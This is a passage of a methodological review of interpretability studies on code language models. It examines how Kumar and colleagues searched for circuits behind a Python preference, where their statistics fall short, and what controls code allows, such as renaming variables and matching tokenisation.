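where the target tokens are typical of the other language, such as `fn` for Rust, and the Python tokens include `def`. The separation S is Δ for the target prompt minus Δ for the Python prompt, so it can range from −2 to 2. For CodeLlama-7B and Rust, the two values are 0.82 and −0.69, which gives a separation of 1.51.

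Kumar and colleagues call this a preference, but a model that simply followed the tag would have a separation close to 2 without preferring either language. The components they search for are therefore mainly those that carry information about which language the prompt specifies. Kumar and colleagues recognise the problem and also tested ten instructions without a tag, such as a request for a function that adds two numbers. The average then leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 cases, by 0.01 to 0.39, and the three exceptions were all for PHP.

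The search has three steps:

1. Replace each component's activation on the target prompt with its mean, and keep the k components whose ablation lowers Δ the most. This number k is the component budget.
2. Patch these candidates from the target prompt into the Python prompt. Starting with the one that has the largest effect, add components until the circuit reaches 90% of the effect of all k together.
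3. Compare the circuit's effect with that of 30 random sets of the same size, and correct for the number of settings tested.

The study covers five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with Rust, C# and PHP as target languages. It has 55 settings in all, since some combinations appear with two budgets or two sets of prompts:

| Prompts and models | Budget | Circuit beats random sets | Patching makes Δ positive | Steering changes the top token |
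|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, base models | 12 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Templates, base models | 40 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Templates, tuned models | 12 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Natural code, base models | 12 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Steering here means taking the average difference between the two prompts' activations, multiplying it by a chosen strength, and adding the result to the circuit's components. At high strengths it often damaged the output. In Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, for example, steering towards C# at a strength of 4 put 126 pieces of C# syntax into answers that should have contained none.

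### What a larger component budget changes

Only CodeLlama-7B's circuit for Rust beat the random sets with a search budget of 12, but six circuits did with a budget of 40. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a claim about localisation depends on the search budget as well as the model, and they recommend reporting results over a range of budgets.

The six circuits differ greatly in strength. Two raised Δ by 0.61 and 1.25, while the other four raised it by 0.02 to 0.07, from starting values of about −0.7 to −0.9. The circuit for Rust in CodeLlama-7B, one of the weaker four, has an average effect of 0.066 in the comparison with random sets, but the separate patching results show a change only from −0.693 to −0.692. An effect this small can pass a significance test without explaining the behaviour.

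A larger budget can reveal a real circuit because the first step keeps components that are necessary on the target prompt, while the second searches for components that are sufficient to change the Python prompt. A component with a backup may be sufficient without being necessary, so a small budget can leave it out. This may have happened with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and PHP. The search found nothing with a budget of 12, but with a budget of 40 it found four components that raised Δ from −0.91 to 0.50 and also worked for steering at the lowest strength.

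But a larger budget also gives the search more chances to pick components that look good by accident. The second step selects components by their patching effect, and the third tests the same kind of effect, apparently on the same 64 prompt pairs. The random sets aren't selected this way. To make the comparison fair, the researcher would draw 40 random components, apply the same selection to them, and test the result on prompts that neither search had used. If the number of successful circuits still rose with the budget, selection couldn't explain the increase.

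The random sets match the circuits in size but apparently not in component type. The extracted circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks, and the one for CodeLlama-7B and Rust is a single MLP block in layer 9. That model has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks, so a random set of 30 components would contain fewer than one MLP block on average. The circuit may have outperformed the random sets only because MLP blocks have larger effects than heads. Comparing the layer 9 block with the other 31 would settle this.

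In five results, the circuit had a significant effect in the wrong direction and made the model more confident in Python. All five came from searches that found no smaller subset and returned every candidate. Kumar and colleagues treat these as failed searches and suggest that patching late components puts the model into a state that doesn't fit the prompt. However, returning every candidate isn't a reliable sign of failure, because the largest effect in the right direction, 1.27 in the tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Rust, also came from a circuit that contained all 12 candidates.

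They also conclude that no single component is essential, because leaving out any one of the 12 components used to steer CodeLlama-7B towards Rust didn't reduce its accuracy. But the model already scored 100% on these prompts without steering, so leaving out a component couldn't have lowered the score. The test therefore doesn't show how the behaviour is distributed.

### Why the preference almost disappears on natural code

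The average separation on the template prompts is about 1.6. Kumar and colleagues repeated the measurement on 128 pairs of functions from XLCoST, a collection of equivalent programs in several languages, and found a separation of less than 0.012 in all ten settings.

The original result may be a template artefact. The components might respond to the tag or to the short example functions and play no part in ordinary code. Alternatively, the measurement on natural code may have been taken at the wrong position. The template prompts end where a new function has to begin, while the natural ones end wherever the pair ends. If the next token is likely to be a variable name or a number, the model will give almost no probability to `def` or `fn`, whatever language it is writing.

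Kumar and colleagues favour the second reading, and the results support it. If the model were choosing between `def` and `fn` but leaned towards Python regardless of the prompt, Δ would be clearly negative for both prompts. Instead, it is between −0.008 and 0.011 for all the prompts. Because Δ is a difference, large probabilities for both groups of tokens could still cancel, either on single prompts or in the average. This is unlikely in all ten settings, but publishing the two sums separately would rule it out. The same doubt applies to the prompts without a tag, because a model may respond to an instruction with a line break or an explanation before writing any code.

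The fall from 1.6 to 0.01 therefore neither shows nor rules out that the original result was a template artefact. A better test would use a parser to find every place in a natural program where a function definition begins, and cut the program just before it. If the total probability of the two groups of tokens is high there, a large separation means that the result extends beyond the templates, while a small one means that the templates created it.

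We also learn nothing new about localisation from the natural prompts. No circuit beat the random sets in those ten settings, which cover C# and PHP with a budget of 12, and none did on the template prompts for the same languages and budget.

### How many independent prompts are there?

The 64 template pairs come from only four functions, which add two numbers, square a number, greet someone and check whether a number is even. The significance test uses the circuit's effect on each pair. If it treats the pairs as independent, it overstates the amount of evidence, because pairs from one template are likely to give similar results. With 16 pairs per template and a correlation ρ between the results within a template, the effective number of pairs is

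64 / (1 + 15ρ)

The effective sample size is 64 when ρ is 0, about 7.5 when ρ is 0.5, and 4 when ρ is 1. In the last case, the true standard error is four times as large as the one calculated from 64 independent pairs. The two large effects might still be significant after correcting for this, but the small ones with corrected p-values of about 0.03 probably wouldn't.

Averaging the results within each template would avoid the problem but leave only four numbers. Even if all four favoured the target language, a one-sided sign test would give a p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625. Adding variable names or random component sets wouldn't help. The study needs more kinds of function, and the researcher should extract each circuit from some of them and test it on the rest. The same applies to the parentheses prompts, where 150 test numbers in one template are closer to one independent example than to 150.

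### Controls that code allows and confounds it adds

Renaming a variable throughout a program leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so it can show whether a circuit tracks the variable or its name. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the prompt sets a variable to either `set()` or an empty string, and the model later has to continue with `.add` or `+=`. They interpreted a circuit from prompts where the variable is always called `current`. One head copies this name to the place where the variable gets its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place again. These prompts can't show whether the heads would do the same for another name, such as `total`. Gao and colleagues also built a version with varying names, which could test whether the circuit transfers. The new names should have the same number of tokens as `current` and a similar frequency, or the renaming will introduce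 a second difference.

Activation patching misses the heads that copy a name when both prompts in a pair use the same name, even if the names vary between pairs. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason for using mean ablation. A third prompt with a different name would let patching detect these heads too.

Parallel programs offer a different control because they perform the same computation in different languages. But changing the language changes many cues at once. Kumar and colleagues' Python and Rust prompts differ in the language name, the example function and the comment symbol, so a circuit that detects `//` could look like a circuit for Rust. Mixed prompts, such as a Python function followed by a Rust tag, would show which cue the components respond to.

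Tokenisation can change the task even when the code looks the same. Gao and colleagues use strings that open directly after a parenthesis, because `("` and `('` are always single tokens in their model, while a quotation mark alone may merge with different neighbours. Their circuit may therefore not apply to strings that open elsewhere, as in `name = "`. In the parentheses task, one to four closing parentheses form a single token but five don't, so closing five requires two predictions instead of one. If two models have different tokenisers, the same line of code may give them different tasks, which alone may explain a difference between their circuits.

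Even the choice of a replacement word can mislead researchers. In one study of docstrings, they replaced `param` with `arg`, expecting the two to be equivalent, and were confused by the result until they noticed that the model treats `param` specially.

Indentation is harder to separate from syntax because it is part of Python's grammar. A `break` statement always belongs to a loop and usually stands on an indented line, while most `import` statements start at the left margin. A component that tracks indentation could therefore look specific to `break` or `import`. In the docstring model, a line break followed by six spaces is a single token, and head 1.4 responds to it much as it does to `param`. Placing `pass` and `break` at the same depth inside the same loop removes the difference in indentation, and placing imports inside functions does the same for `import`. The parser can confirm that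 each altered program is still valid and contains the intended construct.
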